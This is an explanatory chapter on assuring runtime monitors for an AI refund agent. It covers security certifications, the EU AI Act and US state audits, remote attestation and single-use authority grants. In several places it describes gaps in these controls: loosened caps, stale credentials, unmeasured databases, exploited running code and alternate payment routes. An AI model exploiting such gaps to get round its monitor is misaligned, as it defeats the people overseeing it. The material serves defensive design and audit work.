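| Do not deploy | The worst permitted outcome is unacceptable, and nobody can exclude it or recover from it | An agent that can delete the only copy of the order archive | The work goes undone, or people do it and make their own mistakes |

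The shop can make this choice separately for each of the agent's powers. It can keep using the agent for refunds, remove its permission to delete files, and reconsider that permission once the archive has a backup the agent cannot reach.

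## Reading a certificate: what was examined and what was not

An organization that buys its monitor usually cannot read the vendor's proofs or rerun the vendor's tests, so it must rely on someone who has examined them. Suppose the vendor sends a page with logos for Common Criteria, "FIPS 140-3 Inside", SOC 2 Type II and ISO/IEC 42001. The four examinations covered different things, and the last two mainly concerned the vendor's company.

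### Seven questions for any certificate

1. What did the examiner look at: a product, a component, an organisation or a management process?
2. Against which criteria, and who chose them?
3. Which version did the examiner look at, and in which configuration?
4. Does the result apply to one date or to a period?
5. Who did the examining, and who paid?
6. What did the examiner take for granted?
7. What happens after a change?

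The shop should ask for the documents behind the logo, since the answers are there. If the documents don't answer a question, the shop should assume that nobody examined that point. It can then check which rows of the assumptions table it filled in for R2 the certificate supports.

The schemes below hardly differ on the fifth question, since in all of them the examined company pays for the examination or carries it out itself. *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023), a study of several thousand Common Criteria certificates, argues that being paid by the examined company gives laboratories a reason to pass products that should fail.

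### Common Criteria

Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating security products such as firewalls, operating systems and chips. An accredited laboratory evaluates the product, and a national authority reviews the laboratory's work and issues the certificate. Patel (2026), in *SoK*, describes the process as a former evaluator. Patel's experience comes from one American laboratory between 2019 and 2021, so the account is better evidence of how evaluations go wrong than of how often they do.

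The laboratory evaluates a "target of evaluation". Common Criteria (2022) allows this to be a whole product, part of one, or several products together, and forbids anyone to present the evaluation of a part as an evaluation of the whole. (ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026) is a newer edition of this part of the standard.) The vendor defines the target's boundary in the "security target", which also lists the threats, the requirements the product must meet and the assumptions about its surroundings. The authority publishes the security target and a certification report, but not the laboratory's detailed findings.

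The assumptions deserve the closest reading, because the laboratory takes them as true without testing them. Suppose the security target for the shop's monitor assumes that all the agent's tool calls reach the monitor, that the clock is right and that the company directory identifies supervisors correctly. The evaluation would cover how the monitor computes R2, but not complete mediation, the clock or the login that R1 depends on. Patel points out that each such assumption may be reasonable, but that enough of them leave little for the evaluation to test. Janovsky and colleagues describe a certified network camera whose evaluation assumed that no attacker could connect to the local network, so the laboratory probably never tested the camera's network interface.

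Many certificates also give an evaluation assurance level, from EAL1 to EAL7. The level measures how deeply the laboratory looked, as the definitions in Common Criteria (2022) make clear:

| Level | What the laboratory gets to see, besides interfaces and manuals | Attacker the product must resist |
|---|---|---|
| EAL2 | A basic description of the architecture | Basic |
| EAL3 | A fuller description of the design, and more complete tests | Basic |
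| EAL4 | The design of each module and the implementation | Enhanced-basic |
| EAL5 | Partly formal design descriptions | Moderate |
| EAL6 | A formal model of selected security policies | High |
| EAL7 | A formal specification and high-level design | High |

The evaluation assurance level (EAL) does not measure how good the product's rules are. A monitor that enforced a cap of €5 million a day could reach EAL6 if its developers supplied enough evidence that it did so.

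The United States has dropped the levels. Each product there must exactly match a published list of requirements for its category, which makes products easier to compare. According to Patel, evaluators analyze vulnerabilities by searching public sources for known flaws, then trying to exploit what the search suggests, as an attacker with limited time and ordinary equipment would. Buyers who read "penetration testing" tend to expect a much more extensive test.

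Patel also explains why it is hard to evaluate refusals, which are the main purpose of a monitor. A recording shows when a device accepts a connection, but when the device correctly rejects a wrong password over an encrypted connection, the recording shows only that the connection closed, and the evaluator can't prove that it closed for the right reason. A monitor that logs the rule behind each refusal is therefore easier to evaluate. AI components are harder still, because an evaluator checks a list of required behaviours, while a model's behaviour is learned and may change whenever its weights do. Patel considers it an open problem what to require of such a component. Common Criteria therefore suits the small program that checks R2 much better than it suits a language model that judges doubtful actions, like the one in *Kairos*.

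One certificate shows how narrow the answer to the third question can be. In 2025 Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) certified a family of Infineon security chips at EAL6 with some additions, valid until 30 September 2030. The certificate lists the chips by code, two firmware versions (80.512.03.0 and 80.512.03.1), an optional cryptographic library and the user manuals. It does not cover the same chips with any other firmware. BSI's *Certification Report EUCC-3087-2025-12-0001* (2025) covers another Infineon family under the EU's version of the scheme, which a 2024 regulation established. That certificate names the laboratory, TÜV Informationstechnik, so a buyer can look up who did the work.

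When the monitor's vendor releases a security patch, the shop must either install it and stop running the certified version, or keep that version with its known flaw. Common Criteria has a procedure for extending a certificate to small updates, but Patel writes that it is too slow to keep up with attackers. The shop should normally install the patch. The configuration can also drift without a patch, for instance when an engineer switches off a check to investigate a fault and forgets to restore it. The certificate then stays in place because nobody is monitoring the configuration.

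### FIPS 140-3

FIPS 140-3 is an American standard for cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that encrypts data, signs messages and manages keys. An accredited laboratory tests the module, and a programme run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and Canada checks the results. NIST's public list gives the version that passed and, where relevant, the operating environment.

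In vendors' wording, "validated" means that the module went through this process and has a certificate number. "Compliant" means that the vendor believes its product meets the standard, but the product has not been through the process. "FIPS 140-3 Inside", the phrase on the page the shop received, means that the product contains a validated module. NIST states that this gives no assurance that the product uses the module correctly. For example, the shop's monitor might use the module to verify the digital signature on a supervisor's approval. The module could correctly report that the signature is forged, and a faulty monitor could still make the payment.

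A cryptographic module's validation stays on the active list for five years, according to NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program*. NIST scheduled all remaining certificates under the older standard, FIPS 140-2, to move to a historical list on 21 September 2026. *Deconstructing FIPS 140-3*, an August blog post by the consultancy Corsec, still gave that date and quoted the programme's advice that federal agencies should not buy modules on the historical list for new systems. A historical certificate has not been revoked, but it is old or the rules have changed, so the documents may no longer describe how to use the module properly. An organisation may reasonably keep using such a module for a while, but a vendor that advertises FIPS 140-2 today should be able to say when its FIPS 140-3 validation will be finished.

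### SOC 2 Type I and Type II

A SOC 2 report is an accounting firm's opinion on a service provider's controls, judged against criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. Accountants call such an opinion an attestation, but it is unrelated to cryptographic attestation.

A Type I report covers whether the controls are suitably designed as of one date. A Type II report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six or twelve months. Suppose one of the vendor's controls requires two people to approve every change to the monitor's software. For Type I, the auditor checks that this procedure exists and would work if people followed it. For Type II, the auditor also checks a sample of the changes made during the period for the two approvals.

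Sampling is a sensible way to audit a company, but it often misses rare failures. If the vendor made 1,000 changes and ten lacked a second approval, an auditor who checks 25 at random has only about a 22% chance of finding at least one of the ten. A monitor that checks every action doesn't miss failures through sampling, though it checks different things from an audit.

The vendor writes its own list of controls and chooses some of the criteria. Security is always included, but availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy are optional. Processing integrity is closest to the shop's concerns, because it covers whether a system handles data completely, accurately and with authorisation. A report without it gives the shop little reason to believe the vendor's service adds up refunds correctly.

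The report may also list controls that the customer has to run, such as limiting who at the shop may change the €200 threshold. If the shop neglects these, the auditor's opinion does not extend to the shop's use of the service. A report covering January to June is also not evidence about October. Vendors often cover the later months with their own letter, not written by the auditor, stating that nothing important has changed.

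### ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation manages its work with AI. The organisation needs an AI policy, people responsible for it, a method for assessing risks and effects on people, internal audits and a way to correct problems. ISO writes the standard, but independent certification bodies issue the certificates, which are normally valid for three years with a check each year.

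The auditor examines this management system, not any particular model. A company can hold the certificate and still release an agent that confuses two customers called M. Lind, provided it assessed the risk and followed its own procedures. A buyer can check the scope statement to see which parts of the company the certificate covers, since these may not include the team that builds the monitor. A buyer can also check the "statement of applicability", which lists the standard's suggested controls that the company uses and explains why it left out the others. The certificate gives the shop some reason to expect that a complaint about a wrong refund will reach someone responsible for handling it.

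### Conformity assessment under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires a conformity assessment before a provider puts a high-risk AI system on the market. The provider has to show, among other things, that the system keeps logs, is accurate enough for its purpose and lets a person interrupt it with a stop button or something similar. (Khan's tests are a reminder that a stop button can exist without stopping everything.)

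Who carries out the assessment depends on the system. Article 43 of the Act distinguishes three cases:

- For most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, credit scoring and access to education, the provider assesses its own system.
- For biometric systems, such as those that recognise faces, the provider may do so only if it has fully applied official standards or specifications. Otherwise an outside organisation that a government has approved, called a notified body, must carry out the assessment.
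- For AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as lifts, the provider generally follows the procedure in those laws, which may involve a notified body.

"Conformity assessed" in a brochure can mean that the provider checked its own system. Such a check has some value because the provider has to keep the technical documentation and authorities can ask for it, but it is not a third party's certificate. The provider has to repeat the assessment after a substantial modification. Changes to a system that keeps learning don't count as substantial modifications if the provider planned and documented them in advance.

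These duties do not apply yet. The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. An agent that only handles refunds is probably not high-risk, but it probably would be if the shop also let it decide which customers are creditworthy enough to pay by instalments.

### Audits of AI developers in Illinois and California

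The laws in Illinois and California apply to the companies that make the largest models, not to the vendor of a monitor or the shop that uses it. Illinois Senate Bill 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, is the first US law to require yearly independent audits of AI developers' safety practices, according to Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law*. The audit requirement applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million.

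Each of these developers has to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and the auditor checks whether the developer complies. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* gives 1 January 2028 as the start date for the framework and the audits, so no audit has taken place under the law yet. The public will get a redacted summary, while the state's emergency management agency and attorney general will get the full report. A ban on materially false statements about catastrophic risk or compliance with the framework starts a year before the audits.

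California's SB 53, signed in September 2025 and in force since January 2026, also requires large developers to publish a safety framework but does not require an independent audit.

TechNet, an industry group, objected that auditors in Illinois would have to make highly subjective judgements without national standards, as CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill* reports. Daniel Didech, who sponsored the bill in the House, replied that small specialist firms and large accounting firms can already do the work. That shows auditors are available, but it doesn't answer the objection, because two capable auditors without common criteria may reach different verdicts on the same developer. Shaw Local's *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* (2026) reports that Jon Iwry, a researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, regards audits as a minimum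 safeguard, while a coalition of start-ups complained about the cost to companies with few or no lawyers. The start-ups' objection is weaker than TechNet's, because almost no company of that kind has revenue of $500 million.

### The schemes side by side

| Scheme | What the examiner looks at | Version or period | After a change | Can it stop an action? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Criteria | A product or part of one, against its security target | An exact version in an exact configuration | Small updates can extend the certificate, larger ones need a new evaluation | No, though the certified product may |
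| FIPS 140-3 | A cryptographic module | An exact version, for five years | The vendor has to update the validation | No |
| SOC 2 Type I | The design of a company's controls | One date | No effect until the next report | No |
| SOC 2 Type II | The design and operation of those controls | A past period | No effect until the next report | No, though some of the controls may |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | The way an organisation manages AI | Usually three years, with yearly checks | The yearly check may cover it | No |
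| EU AI Act | A high-risk AI system, often examined by its own provider | Before sale, from December 2027 or August 2028 | A substantial modification needs a new assessment | No, but it can keep a system off the market |
| Illinois SB 315 | A large developer's compliance | Yearly, from 2028 | The next yearly audit may cover it | No, but the state can seek penalties afterwards |
| California SB 53 | Requires no independent audit | – | – | No |

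### How well certificates predict security

In 2017 researchers showed that software in many Infineon chips generated weak cryptographic keys, whose secret part an attacker could work out. Laboratories had certified these chips at high levels, which assume a highly capable attacker. Estonia's identity cards used one of the chips, and Janovsky and colleagues report that the government learned of the flaw only shortly before an election with online voting. They later linked 16 certificates directly to the flaw and found 119 more that referred to those 16.

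Another flaw in Infineon chips became public in 2024. An attacker who measured a chip's electromagnetic emissions could extract a secret key and clone the security token that contained it. Roche presents the discovery in *EUCLEAK* and quotes a product description stating that the chip family can reach EAL6 and above. In *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks*, Kondziela (2025) describes how a second laboratory reproduced the attack. Patel describes a cheaper attack, in which researchers defeated a certified PIN-entry device with a small hole in the case and a paperclip.

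These cases prove that a certified product can have a serious flaw, but they can't show how common such flaws are, since people remember these cases because the products were certified. Janovsky and colleagues tried to count the flaws by collecting 5,356 Common Criteria certificates, 1,631 of them still active, and using software to match the products with a public database of known vulnerabilities. They found at least one vulnerability for 362 certificates, or about 7%. The true share is probably higher, since many flaws never reach the database. About 59% of the vulnerabilities became public after the certification date. The rest were already public by then, although some of the certified products may have contained a fix.

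Janovsky and colleagues found that higher assurance levels did not go with fewer vulnerabilities (the correlation was −0.02, indistinguishable from zero) but did go with less severe ones (−0.28, where −1 would mean that severity always falls as the level rises). Six of the nine individual requirements they examined, including independent testing and vulnerability analysis, had a similar relationship with severity. Correlations between −0.24 and −0.35 are better described as modest than as strong, the word the paper uses.

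The study has no comparison group of uncertified products, so it can't show whether certification makes products safer. Developers who aim for a high level may build smaller products and work more carefully. The analysis also leaves out smartcards, because that industry rarely reports flaws to the database, so it provides little evidence about chips like Infineon's. A buyer can treat a high level as a weak reason to expect less severe flaws.

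Janovsky and colleagues also read 25 updates to certificates for products with a known vulnerability. In one case the vendor apparently left the vulnerable feature in the product and revised the manual so that users would keep it switched off. Another update fixed three flaws that were already public when the product was first certified three years earlier. Several vendors argued that a flaw lay outside the target of evaluation and gave their reasons only in a confidential document. A vendor's account of what happens after a change therefore needs as much scrutiny as the original certificate.

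### The allegations against Delve

A certificate is also worth little if nobody did the examination. In March 2026, IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* reported accusations against Delve, a start-up whose software helps companies prepare for audits such as SOC 2. Delve told the magazine Inc. in January that it had more than 1,000 customers in over 50 countries.

*Delve*, an anonymous article published under the name DeepDelver, alleges that the company Delve invented evidence of tests and board meetings that never took place, and wrote conclusions that audit firms signed without checking. Corporate Compliance Insights, a trade publication, attributes the article to a group of former customers working from a leaked spreadsheet. The publication says the group examined 494 SOC 2 reports and alleged that 493 were nearly identical.

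The allegations are unproven. Similar wording alone would be weak evidence, because many honest reports start from the same template, but identical test results at hundreds of companies would be much harder to explain. IANS points out that if the reports are flawed, the companies that relied on them may be the ones who face legal trouble.

The case shows that a name on a report's cover is not enough to establish who examined the controls, though it does not show that any of Delve's customers had poor security. The shop can contact the audit firm directly to confirm that it issued the report. It can also read the section that describes the tests. If that section could apply equally well to any other company, the shop should ask the auditor what they examined.

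### What certification adds to a monitor

Advocates of run-time control argue that a certificate shows that a rule existed, but not that it was followed. An article published by ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, illustrates this with an AI assistant that summarises a transaction for an employee, using documents the employee has no clearance to read. A perfect log would help an investigator later, but by then the employee has read the summary. According to the article, organisations need a control that can intervene before the answer appears, but most don't have one.

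This is right about what an audit can prevent, but it understates what it can show. A Type II report is evidence that a control worked during a past period, even if the auditor checked only a sample.

Certification schemes examine whether a policy is suitable less thoroughly than their defenders imply. Defenders argue that certification covers matters no monitor can judge, such as suitability, since a monitor enforces a wrong cap as strictly as a right one. A Common Criteria evaluation considers whether a product's controls would counter the threats in its security target, but it takes the list of threats as given. If the vendor leaves out "the agent pays the wrong customer", the laboratory has no reason to test for it. An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor checks that the company assesses its risks, but not that €5,000 is the right cap.

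The defenders have a stronger case on the question of who may change the policy. Whoever administers the monitor can usually loosen its rules. An auditor can find out who has that power, whether a second person reviews their changes and whether former employees still have access. Common Criteria evaluations also cover how the vendor controls changes to its software and, from EAL2 upwards, how it prevents tampering during delivery to customers.

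They also have a good point about the monitor itself. Anderson required a monitor that people can examine, but a buyer benefits only if somebody has examined it. An evaluation provides that examination, and the security target lists the assumptions the shop has to satisfy on its own premises. According to both Patel and Janovsky and colleagues, a Common Criteria evaluation takes months to years and costs hundreds of thousands of dollars. That expense can make sense for a vendor with many customers, but hardly for a shop that wrote its own monitor and could pay a specialist to read the code for a few days.

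If the shop can afford only one of the two at first, it should choose the monitor, because an auditor can't reverse a €320 refund. It can then ask for an audit of what the monitor doesn't check. The shop's own auditor could examine every change to the limits over six months, since there will be few, and compare the monitor's log with the payment provider's statement for a sample of days. Suppose a manager raised the daily cap to €20,000 in March and lowered it again in April. The monitor would have enforced both caps correctly, so its log would show no violation. The auditor would find the change and could ask the manager why they made it.

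## Tying a certificate to the system that is running

The shop's auditor finds the €20,000 cap only months after the manager set it. Remote attestation can move part of that check to just before a payment is made. One machine supplies cryptographic evidence of the software and configuration it is running, and another releases something valuable, such as a payment key, only if both match an approved version.

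### From a measurement to a payment key

Suppose the monitor runs on its own server, which has a security chip with a signing key that ordinary software cannot read. A separate key service holds the credential for issuing refunds. The server and the key service go through four steps before the agent can issue a refund.

First, the server measures its software. As it starts, each component calculates a fingerprint of the next one before running it. The fingerprint is a cryptographic hash *H*, a short string computed from a file's contents, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash. The chip combines the fingerprints of the components *c*₁, *c*₂, … into one running value:

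*r*₀ = 0, *r*ᵢ = *H*(*r*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ *H*(*c*ᵢ)),

where ‖ means that one string follows the other. At the shop, the components are the start-up code, the operating system, the monitor and the policy file, so the result is *r*₄. Software can add to the running value but cannot set it back without restarting the server, so *r*₄ depends on all four components and on their order.

Second, the key service sends a fresh random number, and the chip signs it together with the result, *r*₄, and a public key that the monitor has just generated. The random number stops an attacker from reusing an earlier report. Without the public key, an attacker could obtain a genuine report from the approved server and use it to collect the credential on a different server.

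Third, the key service checks the signature against the chip maker's certificate and looks for *r*₄ on a list of approved values.

Finally, if it finds a match, it encrypts a refund credential so that only this monitor can read it, and sets the credential to expire after ten minutes. If it finds no match, the agent cannot pay anyone.

The list of approved values links the running system to the certificate. A Common Criteria certificate names a version, such as "firmware 80.512.03.1", but a key service needs a fingerprint to compare. Ideally, the laboratory calculates and publishes the fingerprint of the software it examined. If the vendor supplies the fingerprint afterwards, the shop has to trust the vendor's claim that it belongs to the examined version. The shop also has to add its own policy file, which no laboratory has seen.

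### What the fingerprint covers at the shop

Suppose version 12 of the monitor, with limits of €200 and €5,000, gives a value that begins with 7c1e. If the manager raises the cap to €20,000, the value might begin with b940 after the next start. That new value is not on the list, so the key service refuses. This works only because the start-up process measures the policy file. If it measured nothing after the monitor's program, the value would be the same whatever the file contained.

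| Change | Does the fingerprint change? |
|---|---|
| The vendor patches the monitor | Yes, and refunds stop until somebody approves the new value |
| The manager edits the cap in the policy file | Yes, if the server measures that file |
| The manager edits a cap that the monitor reads from a database | No |
| The warehouse logs a coat under the wrong M. Lind | No |
| The company that hosts the AI model updates it | No |
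| Somebody copies the finance department's key to the agent's machine | No |

The wrong entry for M. Lind would matter if the shop had made R5 enforceable by letting the monitor consult a record of debts. The shop can restrict who may write to the record and have the warehouse scanner sign each entry. The monitor can then verify where an entry came from, but not whether the right customer's parcel was on the scanner. Measuring the record as well wouldn't solve this, because the record changes with every sale and return. Someone would have to approve a new fingerprint many times a day, and approving it would mean checking the debts.

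If the monitor attests at 10:00 and somebody edits the policy at 10:01, the credential still works for nine minutes. If the payment provider accepts a refund of up to €1,000 every second, that is long enough to lose €540,000. The monitor should therefore discard its credential and attest again whenever it loads a policy. A separate limit at the provider is still worth having.

If the manager who edits the cap can also add b940 to the approved list, attestation will record the change but not prevent it. The list needs an owner other than the people whose changes it is meant to catch.

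### Attested AI systems and the limits of the hardware

Companies already attest AI workloads. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, introduced in 2024, handles requests too demanding for a phone, and the phone sends data only to servers that attest that they are running software listed in a public log. NVIDIA's data-centre processors, beginning with the H100, can produce signed reports about their state, and large cloud companies rent virtual machines that support attestation. These systems mainly protect customers' data from whoever operates the computers, and they don't check what an agent does with a payment tool.

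The shop has less reason to attest the model than to attest the monitor, because R1, R2 and R3 hold whatever the model does. However, the measured error rate applies only to the model it was measured on. If another company hosts that model and offers no attestation, the shop has to trust the company's statement of which version is running.

A signed report is trustworthy only if the chip maker built the chip correctly and kept its own keys secret. Researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from protected hardware by measuring tiny differences in timing or power use, or by attaching equipment to the machine. The flaw in Infineon's chips that became public in 2024 allowed this kind of extraction. Anyone who obtains an attestation key can sign a false report that a machine runs the approved software. Manufacturers often don't promise to resist some physical attacks, so the report's reliability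 also depends on who has physical access to the server.

Even on perfect hardware, the fingerprint identifies which program started but doesn't show whether it has faults. If an attacker exploits a programming error to take over version 12 while it is running, the fingerprint taken at start-up is still 7c1e.

Passing attestation does not authorize everything a machine later requests. Das (2026), in *Attestation-Bound Execution Finality for AI Accelerators and Confidential Workloads*, gives a timeline in which a machine passes attestation, reads outside data, and then produces one action after another while circumstances change. The initial check cannot settle whether the last of those actions is permissible, so that requires a separate decision, with attestation as one input.

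### Withholding authority until the conditions hold

*A Framework for Execution-Time AI Governance* extends this idea to AI governance in general. It was posted on Futurium, a European Commission discussion platform, which does not make it Commission policy. The post separates a "Compute Plane", where the AI model runs, from an "Authority Plane", which holds whatever an output needs to take effect, such as a decryption key or the power to sign. The Authority Plane releases this only after verifying that the approved logic is running, the purpose is still authorised, and conditions such as time and place are met.

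Sangam Das, who describes himself as an independent inventor, sets out a very similar design in more detail in a set of drafts. The most relevant, *Technical Enforcement of the EU AI Act and Global AI Laws* (Das, 2026), is an individual Internet-Draft, a working document submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which standardises internet protocols. It has no standing as a standard, should be cited only as "work in progress" according to its status notice, and expires on 9 March 2027. The IETF lists a companion draft, *Secure and Privacy-Preserving AI Interoperability under Article 6(7)* (Das, 2026), as an individual document with no publication stream. In *The Missing Protocol Layer for the Agentic Internet* (2026), Das calls the concept patent-pending, which matters to anyone who wants to build on it.

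In Das's design, the software writes each proposed action in a standard form and hashes it. A validator checks the action against the policy and issues an authority that is valid only for that hash. The component that carries out the action, such as a payment gateway, recalculates the hash, checks that the authority is current and unused, then uses it up and performs the action in one step. If a supervisor approves a refund of €320 and the software later requests €3,200, the hashes differ and the gateway refuses.

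The authority also carries the policy epoch, Das's term for the number of the policy in force when the validator issued it. Suppose the shop issues an authority at 10:00 under policy 204 and moves to policy 205 at 10:03. The gateway rejects the old authority at 10:04, even though it has not expired. Changing the policy number therefore cancels every outstanding authority without anyone having to find them one by one.

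Das has published a prototype built around a privacy example with invented data. It lacks production-grade attestation and hardware isolation, and its supposedly separate parts run in a single Python process, so it does not show that an administrator of that process would be locked out. Das acknowledges in the draft that the gateway, like any monitor, controls only the actions that pass through it.

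### How far the comparison with HTTPS goes

The Futurium post calls its design "the HTTPS of AI governance". When a browser opens a website over HTTPS, the server presents a certificate issued by a certificate authority, an organisation that browsers are set to trust. In the certificate, the authority confirms that a public key belongs to the website's domain name. The server proves that it has the matching private key, and the two sides then encrypt what they send. By default, the browser refuses to connect without a valid certificate.

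The comparison holds for the refusal. The software checks first and does nothing if the check fails, so nobody has to read a policy document or wait for an audit. An agent's payments should work the same way.

The comparison with HTTPS fits less well for what the software checks. HTTPS establishes that the browser is connected to the named server and that outsiders cannot read or alter the traffic, but not that the content is trustworthy. A fraudster can get a valid certificate for a fake shop's own domain, and customers will then have a secure connection to the fake shop. Das similarly observes that a compromised machine can send a harmful command over a secure connection.

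Checking whether a key belongs to a name is also much simpler than checking whether a refund serves an authorised purpose. *Mythos-Class AI and the Governance Crisis*, a related Futurium post, proposes verifying an "algorithmic logic fingerprint" to show that a running model's behaviour belongs to an approved class, but it gives no method for computing one. A hash of the model's file would not be enough, because the same file can produce a correct refund and later pay the wrong M. Lind.

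### Whether trust becomes unnecessary

HTTPS reduced the number of parties users had to trust, since the owner of a café's wireless network was no longer one of them. Users still relied on certificate authorities and encryption software, and both have failed. In 2011 attackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and issued false certificates for Google and other sites. In 2014 researchers disclosed Heartbleed, an error in widely used encryption software that let outsiders read parts of a server's memory, sometimes including its private key. The Futurium post claims that HTTPS "made trust unnecessary" and that execution-time governance would do the same for AI, but these failures show that the claim about HTTPS is wrong.

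The same is true of the refund agent. With attestation and withheld credentials, the shop no longer has to trust the agent's model to respect R1, and it needs to trust the server's administrator less. It still has to trust the chip maker, the key service, the owner of the approved list, the author of the policy, the approval service and the payment provider. Das likewise writes that the security properties depend on the controls being implemented correctly, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that nobody needs to trust anything.

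The Futurium post also says that the machines running the AI may be fully hostile and that "it does not matter". This is partly right for payments, because the provider will not act without a credential and a hostile machine cannot make one. But the machine can still request a permitted refund for the wrong person, or fail to request any refunds.

The claim is much weaker for information. Withholding authority works when somebody else must accept the action, as a payment provider does, but if the shop's customer records are readable on a hostile machine, the machine's operator can copy them whatever key the Authority Plane withholds. The same weakness applies to the promise in *Mythos-Class AI and the Governance Crisis* that a regulator could veto every token a model generates on foreign hardware, because the hardware's operator may be able to read the text before any gate decides on it.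 Preventing this would require running the model inside protected hardware, and the regulator would then have to trust that hardware after all.

### The objection to a central authority

In a comment under the Futurium post on 19 June 2026, Remy Wehrung objected that the design would inherit the weaknesses of certificate authorities. A single institution with the keys to everyone's AI systems would be an obvious target for attackers and political pressure. Somebody would also have to decide whether to make it public or private, and who should pay for it. Wehrung instead proposed a shared ledger, run by European institutions, researchers and companies, on which fixed programs control when authority is released.

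This is a good objection to a central authority for a whole continent, but the proposed remedy mostly shifts trust to other parties. Someone has to write the programs on the ledger, choose its members and report facts to it. If the warehouse scanned the wrong parcel, a record that M. Lind returned a coat will be wrong even if every member agrees on it. Rules that nobody can change are also awkward for a shop that finds a mistake in its policy. Wehrung's plan runs the AI in protected hardware, so it still requires trusting the chip maker.

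The shop does not need a central authority, because each shop can run its own key service or pay a company to run one. A public log of approved fingerprints, like the one for Apple's servers, would let outsiders notice if a vendor secretly approved a special version for one customer. This would address part of Wehrung's worry without requiring consensus on each refund.

### A standard decision is not a sound monitor

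Certificates for agent controls may one day refer to a common format for such decisions. The specification by Wu and colleagues, with its single-use grants, is a candidate. It is a conformance profile, a list of properties that a product must have before its vendor may claim to follow the specification, and it has four levels:

| Level | What the product provides | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
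| 0 | A clear "allow" or "deny" with a reason, and "deny" if the evaluation fails | The decision may be about a different action from the one that runs |
| 1 | A decision tied to one exact action, the policy versions and the evidence | Nothing makes the payment system follow the decision |
| 2 | Single-use grants, with the final check and the effect in one step | Another route to the payment system may exist |
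| 3 | Decisions that others can recompute, published tests and a comparison of implementations | The same, and all implementations may work from false evidence |

Level 2 is the minimum for claiming full conformance. Wu and colleagues state that even then the claim covers only the declared interface and does not rule out other ways to cause the effect. A shop could buy a Level 3 product and still leave the finance department's key where the agent can read it. Conversely, a short program in front of the only payment connection might be completely sound but not reach Level 1, because it keeps no formal record of its reasoning.

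The format is still useful to an examiner because it shows what a decision was based on. For each piece of required evidence, the product must report whether the evidence is valid, unknown, missing, expired or in conflict with other evidence, and only "valid" counts in favour of the action. The profile also separates a root policy from an operational policy, which may add restrictions to the root policy but not remove any. A certifier could examine a root policy with a cap of €5,000 and let each shop set a lower cap.

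Wu and colleagues tested a small version on 34 prepared cases, and in the final run the decision program and a separate checking program gave the same result on all of them. During development, the two had classified requests with an empty target differently, one as malformed and the other as merely contrary to the user's intent. Testing a single program would not have revealed this ambiguity. The two programs share some code, however, and Wu and colleagues don't claim that the programs are independent.

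A grant under this profile lapses if the action, either policy, the evidence or the relevant context changes. The day's running total is part of the context for R2, so whenever one copy of the shop's agent pays a refund, any grant another copy holds lapses. The software then has to decide again, but it doesn't need to ask the supervisor again if the approval is still valid for that refund.

### Changes that should void an approval

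A grant covers one refund and expires automatically. The shop's approval of the whole arrangement lasts for months, and someone must decide in advance which events end it. Checking the fingerprint detects only some of these events.

| Event | What may no longer hold | How the shop finds out | What to examine again |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new model | The measured error rate, and the verdicts of any model that acts as a judge | A notice from the host, or attestation if the host offers it | A fresh sample of refunds, and the judge's decisions on past cases |
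| A new tool | The claim that every action passes through the monitor | The fingerprint, if the list of tools is measured | Every way the tool can move money or data, including side effects |
| A new policy | The meaning of the rule, and all tests of the old one | The fingerprint and the policy number | Worked cases that must pass and cases that must fail |
| A new permission | The claim that the agent has no stronger credential | A daily comparison with the provider's list of keys | Everything the agent's machine can now reach |
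| A new data source | The evidence behind R3, or behind the substitute for R5 | The fingerprint, if the source's address is measured | Who can write to the source, and how quickly errors come to light |

An event should void only the claims that depend on what it changes. A new model voids the estimate that 5% of refunds go to the wrong people, but not the proof that the monitor adds up refunds correctly, because that proof assumes nothing about the model. A new entry in the warehouse's records voids nothing, but if the shop starts to accept return slips that customers fill in themselves, it should reconsider what the monitor may conclude from this new data source. The shop's table of assumptions for R2 shows which evidence each change affects.

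The vendor's certificate and the shop's approval can also end separately. If the shop adds a tool for issuing vouchers, the certified monitor is unchanged and its certificate stands. But the certificate may assume that every payment reaches the monitor, and vouchers might not, so the shop's approval may no longer hold.

To void an approval, the shop removes the fingerprint from the approved list or raises the policy number. Refunds then wait for staff until somebody repeats the relevant checks. This complicates security patches, because a patched monitor loses its credential when it first starts. The shop should test the patch on a separate machine and approve its fingerprint before installing it. Otherwise someone will be tempted to approve whatever is running to resume automatic refunds.

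Once the patch is installed, the shop should take the old version off the list. The old version's fingerprint still matches what the laboratory examined, so if an attacker reinstalled it, the system would pass attestation despite the known flaw.
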